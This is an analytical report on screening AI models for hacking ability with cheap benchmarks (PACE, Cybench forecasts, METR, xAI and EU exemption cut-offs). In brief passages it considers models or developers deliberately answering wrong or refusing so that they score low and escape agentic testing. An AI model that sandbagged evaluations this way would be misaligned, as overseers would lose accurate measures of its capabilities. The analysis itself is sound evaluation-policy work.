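PACE needs calibration models, which have already taken both kinds of test. Song and colleagues used 14, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Their pool of about 44,000 cheap questions came from 19 existing benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, coding, planning and reading images. The agentic scores came from four benchmarks, all run with the same agent software:

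- GAIA, which asks questions that require web browsing and other tools
- SWE-bench Verified, where the model fixes real bugs in software projects
- SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds screenshots and other images to the bug reports
- SWT-Bench, where the model writes tests that expose a reported bug

For each agentic benchmark, PACE selects 100 questions using two measures. Relevance is the rank correlation between the models' marks on a question and their agentic scores, ignoring the sign, so a question that strong agents tend to get wrong is as useful as one they tend to get right. Leverage measures how strongly a question contributes to the main patterns of right and wrong answers across the whole pool, without using the agentic scores. PACE picks some questions by relevance alone and the rest by relevance multiplied by leverage.

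A linear regression then turns the answers into a predicted score. In its simplest form:

predicted agentic score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀

Each *x* is the model's mark on one question, and each *w* is a weight learned from the calibration models. With 100 weights and so few models, many sets of weights would fit the known scores perfectly, but most would predict new models' scores badly. PACE reduces this problem by compressing the answers into a few summary scores and penalising large weights. It makes a separate prediction from each group of questions and takes a weighted average of these predictions.

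The agentic scores are also noisy, because each benchmark has only 102 to 500 tasks. PACE draws 300 random resamples of the tasks, recalculates every model's score on each, and fits the regression to all 300 sets of scores. Without this step, the average error rose from 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points and the average rank correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model, used the other 13 to select the questions and fit the regression, and then predicted the left-out model's score. They repeated this for all 14 models.

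Testing on a left-out model is essential because, in a pool of 44,000 questions, some will match the models' agentic scores by chance. Suppose six of 13 models answer a question correctly. Of the 1,716 possible sets of six, only the six strongest agents and the six weakest would give a perfect split between strong and weak. If all 44,000 questions split the models six to seven at random, about 50 would give a perfect split. Lasso, a standard method that selects questions and fits weights in one step, had an average error of 0.5 points on the models used to fit it and 5.7 points on left-out models.

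### Accuracy and cost

The costs below multiply the number of tasks by Song and colleagues' estimate of the price per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Agentic benchmark | Tasks | Cost of a full run | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | $63 | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $595 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 102 | $193 | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
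| SWT-Bench | 430 | $421 | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 299 | $318 | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

PACE's average error of 3.8 points is good, but Lasso's was only 7.5 points at its heaviest penalty, where its average rank correlation was zero and it couldn't order the models at all. On SWE-bench Verified, the best version of Lasso had an error of 2.8 points with a rank correlation of just 0.15. PACE's small error on that benchmark is therefore due in large part to the 14 models having similar scores.

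Most of the selected questions cost about one cent or less, and 100 of them cost roughly $1 to $3. The four sets of questions together cost well under 1% of the roughly $1,270 needed to run all four agentic benchmarks. Running a random sample of the agentic tasks cost about 100 times as much as PACE for the same accuracy.

Calibration costs much more. Each calibration model has to answer the whole pool, which costs up to about $890 at the same prices, and also complete the agentic benchmarks. Doing both for 14 models costs about $30,000. An evaluator starting from nothing would have to exempt about 24 later models to recover that money, though published scores could reduce the cost.

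Raising the number of questions per benchmark from 25 to 400 reduced the average error a little, from 4.0 points to 3.3. At 500 questions the error rose slightly, perhaps because the regression had begun to fit chance patterns in so few models.

### Which questions PACE selects

Three benchmarks supplied 260 of the 400 selected questions. PlanBench, which tests planning sequences of actions, supplied 122. VisualWebBench, which tests understanding of web pages, supplied 84. VisualPuzzles, which tests visual reasoning that requires little specialist knowledge, supplied 54.

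Few of the selected questions test knowledge. The published counts imply that at most 12 came from MMLU and GPQA, the pool's two text-only knowledge exams. Another 16 came from MMMU, which combines subject knowledge with images. Even if all 28 tested only knowledge, they would make up 7% of the selection.

This doesn't show that agents can do without knowledge, because PACE skips questions that nearly all of the calibration models answer correctly. For SWE-bench Verified, which involves only text and code, 63 of the 100 questions came from the two visual benchmarks. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding questions. The knowledge questions may also have been too easy for these models, and might be more informative about weaker ones.

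PACE's selection of questions weakens the case for assuming that a security quiz predicts hacking skill. If visual puzzles can help predict which models fix bugs, a question's subject is a poor guide to its predictive value. An evaluator would have to measure that value against an agentic cyber test, and the 19 benchmarks in PACE's pool don't include a dedicated security set.

### From an average error to a safety margin

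A screen based on PACE would compare the predicted agentic score with the score at which danger begins. Because the prediction can be too low, the evaluator needs a safety margin. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average error gives their standard deviation:

standard deviation = mean error × √(π ÷ 2) = 4 × 1.25 = 5 points

One error in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations on the dangerous side, so:

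99% safety margin = 2.33 × 5 = about 12 points

Suppose danger begins at an agentic score of 30%. The evaluator would exempt only models with a predicted score below 18%, and a model whose true score is 30% would then have a 1% chance of being exempted. If danger began at 10%, the cut-off would be below zero and the screen could not exempt any model.

The margin also depends on the test. The same formula gives about 6 points for each of the two SWE-bench tests, 15 for SWT-Bench and 17 for GAIA. Nobody knows which of these an agentic cyber test would resemble.

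A 12-point margin may be too small even for the tests that Song and colleagues used, because large errors may be more common than a bell curve allows. If errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, a mean error of 4 points gives a 99% margin of 15.6 points.

Fourteen models are also too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If the errors follow a bell curve, the margin must rise to about 17 points to give 95% confidence that it covers 99% of them. Without that assumption, the data provide very little information about rare errors. Even if none of the 14 predictions had been too low by more than 12 points, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 19%.

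Eleven of the 14 left-out models had at least one other model from the same developer in the calibration set, such as Claude Opus 4.5 for Opus 4.6. Errors could therefore be larger for a developer's first model.

PACE would also tend to underestimate the strongest agents, because an imperfect regression pulls its predictions towards the average. If the correlation between predicted and actual scores is *r*, a well-calibrated linear prediction places a model that is truly 10 points above average only *r*² × 10 points above it, on average. PACE's Pearson correlation averaged 0.74, which gives 5.5 points. A margin calculated from all models' errors would therefore be too small for the strongest, most dangerous models.

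### Other predictions from benchmark scores

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) divides earlier methods into those that estimate a benchmark score from a few of the benchmark's own questions and those that fill in missing scores using results from other tests. PACE combines the two approaches by using individual questions from other benchmarks. Methods that use whole-benchmark scores cover many more models, and their errors better show what can go wrong.

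An early example is Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They reduced 77 models' scores on standard benchmarks to three underlying abilities, which accounted for about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve linking abilities of this kind to scores on the agentic benchmarks AgentBench and AgentBoard. When fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, the curve closely predicted GPT-4's agentic performance.

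That is a harder test than PACE's, because GPT-4 was much more capable than any model used to fit the curve. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the method fits its curves to the lower end of the range so that it can extrapolate to future models. But success with one prominent model gives little idea of how often the method fails. Ruan and colleagues also found that programming ability contributed most to agentic performance, whereas PACE selected few coding questions for most of its targets. The useful predictors may have changed as nearly all leading models became competent programmers.

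Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and summarised each of 179 models with a single number for general capability. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this number explained an average of 81% of the variation. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained 19% still leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 9 points and a 99% margin of about 20 points.

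The errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the index overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's score and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for code. If a developer concentrated on hacking or related skills, predictions could similarly underestimate its models' scores on a cyber test.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), the largest recent study, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them and predicted those from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, so half of the errors were larger. The paper reports the median because a few large misses would have dominated the average. Such misses also make it risky to calculate a margin by assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

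They also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from earlier releases plus a few scores for the new model. With five known scores, the median error for a typical model was 4.8 points, and with ten it was 2.6. These figures understate the method's error because they include the known scores as predictions with no error. For a model with 21 scores, ten of which are known, ten of the 21 errors are automatically zero.

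Zeng and Papailiopoulos include one agentic cyber test, CyberGym, but the main error figure they report is for all 133 benchmarks combined. They found that two factors account for most of the differences in scores. The first is general capability, and the second separates kinds of task. CyberGym is near one extreme of the second factor, close to competition mathematics and web research, so general capability alone may predict CyberGym scores less well than scores on most other tests.

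PACE's most useful idea for a screen is to estimate how far to trust each prediction, based on the amount of data behind it and how much several prediction methods disagree. Among the most trusted fifth of predictions, the median error fell to 1.8 points. An evaluator could exempt a model only when its predicted score is both low and trusted. That would reduce the risk of wrongly exempting a model, but would send unusual models to the agentic test more often.

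### The errors on Cybench

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts scores on Cybench itself. Its general measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It first projects how ratings will rise over time, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert them into benchmark scores.

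They checked the method on six question benchmarks, where predictions from Elo had a typical error of about 8 points, but didn't report a similar check for Cybench. They did publish Elo ratings and Cybench scores for 13 models, which is enough to attempt one. Each model's predicted score below comes from an S-shaped curve fitted to the other 12 models.

| Model | Elo rating | Predicted Cybench score | Actual Cybench score |
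|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1284 | 9% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1268 | 8% | 15% |
| o1-mini | 1306 | 12% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 1285 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1258 | 8% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1268 | 9% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1274 | 10% | 5% |

The other six models scored 2.5% or 5%, and their predicted scores were within three points of the actual ones. Across all 13 models, the Elo and Cybench rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and the average prediction error was 3.3 points. By these measures, the prediction looks about as good as PACE's.

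It could still have failed as a screen. If the errors are normally distributed, an average error of 3.3 points gives a 99% margin of 9.7 points. Suppose danger began at a Cybench score of 20%. Subtracting the margin would put the cut-off at a predicted score of 10.3%. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of the 13 models to reach 20%, but its predicted score was 9.2%, so the screen would have exempted the only dangerous model.

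All five models that scored 10% or more did better than predicted, as expected if predictions are pulled towards the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight of 40 challenges where the curve predicted about four, so some of the gap may be luck. The models are old and Elo measures what people like in an answer, so a well-chosen set of questions might predict scores better than Elo. But a small average error doesn't guarantee that an exemption rule is safe.

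Pimpale and colleagues also underestimated progress on Cybench. Their best guess was that a model with a well-designed agent would reach 90% in December 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos completed every task before then. They had warned that the forecast might be too cautious because it left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

### Models and agents outside the calibrated range

Evaluators would want to screen mainly models well behind the leaders, since those are the most likely to qualify for exemption. But Song and colleagues calibrated PACE almost entirely on large models at or near the frontier in late 2025 and early 2026. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that low-scoring models are harder to predict than high-scoring ones, and that predictions improve when the data include a model with a similar pattern of scores. The calibration set might contain no similar model for a small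 model trained on hacking transcripts. Even a well-matched set would need regular updates as new models appear.

An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts results on coding tasks by adding the model's ability and the software's contribution, and it can shorten agentic tests by choosing tasks adaptively. If the effects of ability and software simply add, an evaluator can account for better software by raising every model's predicted score by the same amount. But in *Cybench*, giving agents a fuller command-line terminal or web search helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and made GPT-4o do worse. PACE's regression learned from a single agent setup, so it can't show how a model would perform in another one.

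Song and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the selected questions could train a model to answer them, making it look more capable than it is. Under an exemption rule, a developer who wants to avoid the agentic test would instead benefit from a low predicted score, and a few deliberate mistakes on heavily weighted questions might be enough to produce one. Keeping the questions secret, or drawing a new set for each model, would make this harder.

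## Numerical cut-offs in draft safety policies: METR's template and xAI's draft

Someone has to choose the score below which a model may skip the hands-on hacking tests, whatever method is used to predict hacking ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 company policies. Most of them describe dangerous abilities and leave the company to judge from its test results whether a model has reached them. A template by METR and a draft by xAI instead tie a decision to scores on named benchmarks.

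METR's template and xAI's draft use cut-offs for different decisions. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a cyber threshold as the point at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. METR's low-cost thresholds trigger further assessment, as an exemption rule would, while xAI's numbers were for judging safeguards.

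### METR's template: every score must be low

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample policy for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. A developer that adopts it can rely on low-cost evaluations as long as three conditions hold:

- Its models are below a set of general capability thresholds, which should be conservatively below the best scores of early 2024.
- Its models are below a set of "pre-hazard thresholds" on cheap tests of dangerous abilities, well below the scores of human experts and leading models.
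- It has not specially trained its models on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer must start more intensive evaluations and adopt safeguards to match the results. A model that reaches the threshold for programming therefore loses its exemption even if it does badly on facts and mathematics.

METR's example list for general capability includes MMLU, mathematics problems and short programming exercises. For hacking, it suggests eyeballvul, which tests whether models can find known flaws in open-source code, or another test such as Cybench. It doesn't list a set of security knowledge questions. The template would therefore let developers use a small hands-on test to decide whether a larger one is needed, which can make sense because Cybench is much cheaper to run than a simulated network. Cybench is less convenient for this than a quiz, though, because METR expects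 developers who use it to try several kinds of agent software, train the model to use tools and read the transcripts for simple failures.

METR's template leaves all the thresholds blank but lists reference scores next to them, such as GPT-4o's 85.7% on MMLU and Claude 3 Opus's 14.1% on eyeballvul. The eyeballvul figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. METR advises setting the thresholds conservatively because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities, but it gives no method for choosing them. On eyeballvul, a threshold well below 14% would leave little room for a safety margin.

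The third condition denies the exemption to a small model trained on biological sequences, whatever it scores, but no condition does the same for a model trained on hacking transcripts. CTF-Dojo improved a model markedly with only a few hundred such transcripts. The screen might detect this improvement if the developer had chosen Cybench as its cyber test. Adding a fourth condition that excludes models specially trained in offensive security would be safer, and checking it would take almost no effort.

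METR also gives rules for when a developer should run the full evaluation. The developer starts with the first model that reaches any general or pre-hazard threshold. It repeats the evaluation on any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months to catch improvements made after the main training. The six-month rule matters for hacking because training on a few hundred transcripts uses far too little computing power to trigger the fourfold rule.

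These triggers don't apply to models that are still exempt. For those, the developer repeats the cheap tests on its most advanced models during development and before release, forecasts how much more computing power would take a model over a threshold, and reports to an outside auditor every three to six months. A small model specialised in hacking might not count as one of these most advanced models, so the developer could skip even the cheap tests for it.

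### xAI's draft: ceilings for judging safeguards

In February 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft risk management framework with six benchmarks and an example threshold for each. Two concerned hacking:

| Benchmark | Example threshold | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) |
| Cybench | 30% | 35% (the leading model in 2024, with ten attempts per challenge) |

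xAI intended to run all six benchmarks on each future model before public release, so a model that scored 45% on WMDP-Cyber, below the 50% threshold, would still have taken Cybench. xAI would consider its safeguards adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the thresholds.

The distinction affects how to treat a refusal. A model that refuses every hacking task passes a check of its safeguards, but if the purpose is to decide whether it needs more testing, the refusals hide the ability that the evaluator wants to measure. In an extreme case, xAI's later *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% on CyberGym because it refused every task. A month later, SpaceXAI, as the company now also calls itself, put Opus 4.8 at 78.1%, having switched where it could to other developers' own results for their models without safeguards. An evaluator who used the zero as a screening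 score would have excused Opus 4.8 from further testing, although it scored within two points of Grok 4.6 without safeguards.

The draft did not specify whether the ceilings applied with safeguards on or off. It also allowed exceptions, because xAI thought a model with a high risk of cyber misuse might still be worth releasing if it helped defenders more than attackers.

A screening cut-off of 50% on WMDP-Cyber would have been cautious but nearly useless for saving money, because all four models in Meta's comparison scored above 61% and would have gone on to hands-on tests. On Cybench, however, all four were under xAI's 30% ceiling. None solved more than 27.5% of the challenges, with ten attempts at each.

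### What happened to xAI's numbers

The August 2025 version of xAI's framework no longer included either cyber number (xAI, 2025). It still listed WMDP and Cybench as benchmarks, but its only numerical limits were that Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. For hacking, xAI relied on training its models to refuse criminal requests. xAI considered this enough because outside testers had found the models worse than a human professional at realistic attacks that chain many exploits together.

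xAI had already released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Fortune*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the new framework, reports that the model without safeguards scored 79% on WMDP-Cyber and 43% on Cybench, both well above the draft's examples.

The 50% and 30% cut-offs were only examples, and the draft applied to models not yet in development, so Grok 4 didn't break a rule by exceeding them. In another revision, xAI (2025) said Grok 4 began training in about September 2024, months before the draft. Grok 4.1 began training in about May 2025, so the draft could have covered it, but the August framework had replaced the draft by the time Grok 4.1 came out.

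| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench, unguided | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 79% | 43% | not reported |
| Grok 4.1 | 84% | 39% | not reported |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 53% | not reported |
| Grok 4.5 | 83.2% | not reported | 79.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.1% | not reported | 79.7% |

The scores for Grok 4.1, from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), rose five points on the knowledge questions and fell four on Cybench. The Cybench drop is less than two challenges, so it could easily be chance. From Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20, the knowledge score rose seven points and the Cybench score rose 14. Three related models are too few to show whether the knowledge score tracks hacking ability, and xAI stopped reporting Cybench for later models. Grok 4.5, which is newer than Grok 4.20, scored almost eight points lower on WMDP-Cyber, but these documents report no hands-on test that both models took.

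xAI's reasons for accepting the cyber risk also changed. For Grok 4 and 4.1 it compared the models with human professionals. For Grok 4.20, xAI argued that the model didn't exceed the current frontier on Cybench and so probably didn't add much risk. That threshold moves whenever a competitor improves. The EU's Code of Practice also compares a model with others, as a basis for exemption.

The December 2025 revision again mentioned WMDP, listing its scores among the results to assess before release, but still gave no numerical cut-off for hacking. xAI (2026), the framework that took effect in June 2026, names no benchmarks. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving their values, and commits the company to benchmarking its models in "agentic cybersecurity contexts". It also acknowledges that frontier models working as agents can already give attackers meaningful help with finding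 targets and developing exploits.

The July 2026 card for Grok 4.5 reported WMDP scores for biology and chemistry but not for cyber. The August card for Grok 4.6 reported a score of 90.1% on WMDP-Cyber. In the same chapter, SpaceXAI states that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge. Since the public framework gives no numbers for these thresholds, an outsider can't check the claim or tell whether any threshold applies to the cyber questions. Publicity for the next model, Grok 4.7, emphasized refusals. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) relays the company's claim that the model set a record on HackerBench for blocking malicious cyber requests.

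### Deriving a cut-off from costs

xAI's example ceilings were each about five points below a strong 2024 score. A ceiling of that kind keeps a new model slightly behind existing ones, but it takes no account of how likely the model is to be dangerous or how much a mistake would cost. An exemption rule needs both.

Let *C* be the cost of the agentic test and *L* the average loss from failing to test a dangerous model. Skipping the test saves *C*, and the expected loss is *L* multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous. The evaluator should therefore exempt a model only if:

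chance of danger, given the score < *C* ÷ *L*

This is a simplified version of the test threshold from medicine. It assumes that the agentic test catches every dangerous model and never flags a harmless one.

In an invented example, the test costs $50,000 and a miss costs $500 million. Then *C* ÷ *L* is 0.0001, so the chance of danger must be below one in 10,000. Suppose the evaluator thinks, before seeing the score, that the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Writing that prior chance as *p*, the screen has to satisfy:

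negative likelihood ratio < [*C* ÷ (*L* − *C*)] × [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*]

The first bracket is the acceptable odds of danger after the screen, about 1 to 10,000. The second is the inverse of the prior odds, 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. Multiplying them gives a maximum ratio of about 0.0019.

If the screen lets through 50% of harmless models, its false-negative rate can be at most 0.0019 × 0.5 = 0.00095. That requires a sensitivity of about 99.9%, or at most one miss in roughly 1,050 dangerous models. The PERC checklist, combined with the doctor's judgement, had a ratio of 0.12, more than 60 times the 0.0019 allowed here.

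The requirement is so strict because missing one dangerous model would cost far more than skipping one test would save. Among 100,000 such models, 5,000 would be dangerous. A screen that only just met the requirement would exempt 47,500 harmless models and, on average, 4.75 dangerous ones. Skipping the hands-on tests for these models would save about $2.4 billion, and the misses would cost about the same.

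The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Acceptable chance of danger | Highest negative likelihood ratio | Sensitivity needed at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0019 | 99.9% |
| Test costs $1 million | 0.2% | 0.038 | 98.1% |
| A miss costs $5 million | 1% | 0.19 | 90.4% |
| A miss costs $5 billion | 0.001% | 0.00019 | 99.99% |
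| Prior chance of 50% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 99.995% |
| Prior chance of 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 95.0% |
| Prior chance of 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 | no screen needed |

The prior chance is probably the input an evaluator can influence most. A screen with a ratio of 0.1, which is good by medical standards, would be enough only for models whose prior chance of being dangerous was about one in 1,000 or less. The evaluator has to get the chance down that far with other evidence, such as the model's size, its training data and what its developer has built before. If that evidence brings the chance down to one in 10,000, the evaluator can skip both the screen and the hands-on tests.

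The loss is harder to estimate. xAI's draft focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but *L* is the average loss across all the dangerous models that go untested, and most of them may never cause a disaster. If one in ten led to a $1 billion attack and the rest did no harm, *L* would be $100 million and the screen would need a sensitivity of about 99.5%. The test cost should include analysts' time and any delay to the release. If the agentic test also wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, at a cost of $1 million each, that adds about $50,000 to the average cost of testing a model and doubles the acceptable chance of danger to 0.02%.

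### From the likelihood ratio to a score

The calculation so far treats all exempted models as one group. A model just below the cut-off is more likely to be dangerous than one far below it, so the group's average risk can be acceptable even when its highest scorers should have taken the hands-on tests. To place the cut-off, the evaluator needs to know how often dangerous and harmless models get each score.

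The bell curves used earlier to illustrate saturation will do as an example. Harmless models averaged 60% on the questions and dangerous ones 80%, with a standard deviation of 8 points in each group. For a model that scores *s*, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio at score *s* = *e*^[(*s* − 70) × 20 ÷ 64]

Here 70 is the midpoint between the two averages, 20 is the distance between them and 64 is the standard deviation squared. The ratio equals 0.0019 at a score of about 50%, so that should be the cut-off. It matches xAI's example ceiling only by coincidence, since the numbers used here are invented.

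A 50% cut-off exempts about 10 of every 100 models. That saves $500,000 in tests, against an expected loss of about $220,000 from missed models. An evaluator who looked only at the group's average risk would also find a 53% cut-off acceptable, but each model scoring between 50% and 53% adds more expected loss than its exemption saves.

This result relies on the far tail of the curve for dangerous models. At 50%, the curve implies that the screen misses about one dangerous model in 11,000, a rate too low to confirm with data from a few dozen models.

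It also ignores low scores that have nothing to do with knowledge. Suppose one dangerous model in 100 scores like a harmless one because it refuses questions, deliberately gives wrong answers or receives a faulty prompt. The likelihood ratio then can't fall below 0.01, which is five times the limit, so no cut-off on the question set would justify an exemption. Even one such model in 500 would be slightly too many, and the formatting fault in CyberMetric affected four of the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested. An evaluator who wants to use a low cut-off therefore has to check that low scores reflect a lack of knowledge before deciding whether the cut-off should be 50% or 53%.

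### What a miss costs when the agentic test is imperfect

Skipping the test causes a loss only if taking it would have prevented one. The agentic test would have had to catch the dangerous model, and the developer would have had to act on the result. So:

*L* = damage × chance that the test catches the model × chance that the result changes the decision

If the damage is $500 million, the test catches 80% of dangerous models, and the developer delays or restricts half of the models caught, *L* falls to $200 million. The highest acceptable ratio then rises from 0.0019 to 0.0048, and the sensitivity needed at 50% specificity falls slightly, to about 99.8%.

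If a developer would release the model whatever the test found, *L* is zero and the formula perversely implies that the test should be skipped. The same happens if the agentic test is so weak that it never catches anything. In those cases, skipping the test adds no harm only because the testing regime isn't preventing any, and the better remedy is to fix the test or the release policy. A regulator deciding whether to allow an exemption should use the value of *L* that would apply if the developer acted on the results.

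*L* also depends on how soon a missed model gets a full evaluation. If a developer extended METR's six-month rule to exempted models, a missed model on the developer's own servers could do damage only until the next full evaluation caught it. *L* would then cover a few months of damage instead of damage over the model's whole life. For an open-weight model, *L* stays high because the developer can't withdraw the files after the later test.

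### Requiring low scores on several tests

METR's rule that every score must be low makes a screen more sensitive. A dangerous model now escapes only if all the tests miss it. If their misses are independent, the false-negative rates multiply:

combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − sensitivity₁) × (1 − sensitivity₂) × …

combined specificity = specificity₁ × specificity₂ × …

Specificity falls because a harmless model also has to stay below every cut-off. Two screens that each have 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity have a combined sensitivity of 99% and a combined specificity of 25%. Böttcher and Felder analysed the reverse arrangement, where testing stops at the first negative result and sensitivity falls with each test.

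It is a strong assumption that question sets miss dangerous models independently. A model may refuse all security questions, or its hacking skill may come from practice with tools that no quiz measures. Suppose every question set misses the same 2% of dangerous models for reasons like these. Each set still misses 10% of dangerous models in total, but only the misses outside that 2% are independent.

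| Number of screens | Specificity | Sensitivity, independent misses | Negative likelihood ratio, independent misses | Sensitivity, 2% shared | Negative likelihood ratio, 2% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 0.2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25% | 99% | 0.04 | 97.3% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 99.9% | 0.008 | 97.9% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 99.99% | 0.0016 | 98.0% | 0.32 |

Four mediocre screens meet the 0.0019 requirement if their misses are independent, though they exempt only one harmless model in 16. No number of screens meets it if they share a blind spot. In that case, each screen after the second makes a negative result less reassuring, and with four screens a negative result is weaker evidence than with one. This happens because each new screen sends half of the remaining harmless models to the agentic test, while the models in the blind spot are still exempted and make up a growing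 share of the exempted group.

Question sets seem to overlap heavily, since Berriche and colleagues found that a single factor explains most of the variation in security scores. In CAIBench, GPT-5 had the lowest score on both SecEval and CyberMetric, so a rule requiring low scores on both could still have exempted it from hands-on tests. The overlap also limits how far a low general score can lower the prior chance that a model is dangerous. If an evaluator has already lowered that chance because the model did badly on MMLU, a low WMDP-Cyber score adds less evidence than its likelihood ratio suggests.

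A second screen helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. METR's option of using Cybench as the low-cost cyber test has this advantage over adding another quiz. In Meta's data, a 62.5% cut-off on WMDP-Cyber exempted gpt-oss-120b. The model solved 27.5% of the Cybench challenges, so also requiring a score below 25% on Cybench would have sent it on to a larger test, such as a simulated network. The other three models scored above the WMDP-Cyber cut-off, so the combined rule would have exempted none of the four.

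## The EU Code of Practice: exemption by comparison with a reference model

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, a developer can compare its new model with an older model that already counts as safe. If the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks and meets two other conditions, the developer can skip some of the usual checks, including tests by outsiders. This comparison avoids the need to set an absolute score at which danger begins. METR left that number blank, and xAI dropped its examples.

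The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, who can choose to show compliance by signing the Code. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter must assess four risks, including the risk that a model will enable large-scale cyberattacks.

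### Who qualifies

The exemption is in Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter. There Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), define a "safe reference model" as one that meets three requirements:

- The model was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, it must have been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, must have received a report on it.
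- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. It assumes it for other models only if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable.

A new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

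- Scenarios: the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Scores: the new model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- Known differences: the developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds to think the risk is higher.

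The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model, but the Code gives no figure. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another one or to complete everything it skipped.

The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model could be exempt for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The comparison also covers only one version of each model, so a version with extra tools would need its own comparison.

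### What the developer can skip

| Duty | When it no longer applies |
|---|---|
| Tests by independent outside evaluators, on top of the developer's own | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| An updated report to the AI Office every six months, for the developer's most capable models | If the model qualifies on every risk the developer has identified |
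| A public summary of the report on the model | If the model qualifies |
| A public summary of the developer's safety framework | If all the developer's models qualify |

The developer still has to run its own evaluations. It must give the model tools and software at least as good as those a likely attacker would use. For hacking, this strongly suggests an agentic test, although the Code doesn't name one. Before release, the developer must send the AI Office a report explaining how both models meet the criteria. It must also monitor the model after release, report serious incidents, and update its report if the case for accepting the risks weakens.

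Appendix 2 is therefore narrower than a full exemption from agentic testing. METR reads it more broadly in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the Code. The policy would let a developer run "lighter-touch evaluations" of a qualifying model, just to confirm that the model stays within known bounds. Samwald and colleagues also provide for lighter tests, but as additional checks at set points in a model's life. METR warns that its sample may not fully comply with the Code.

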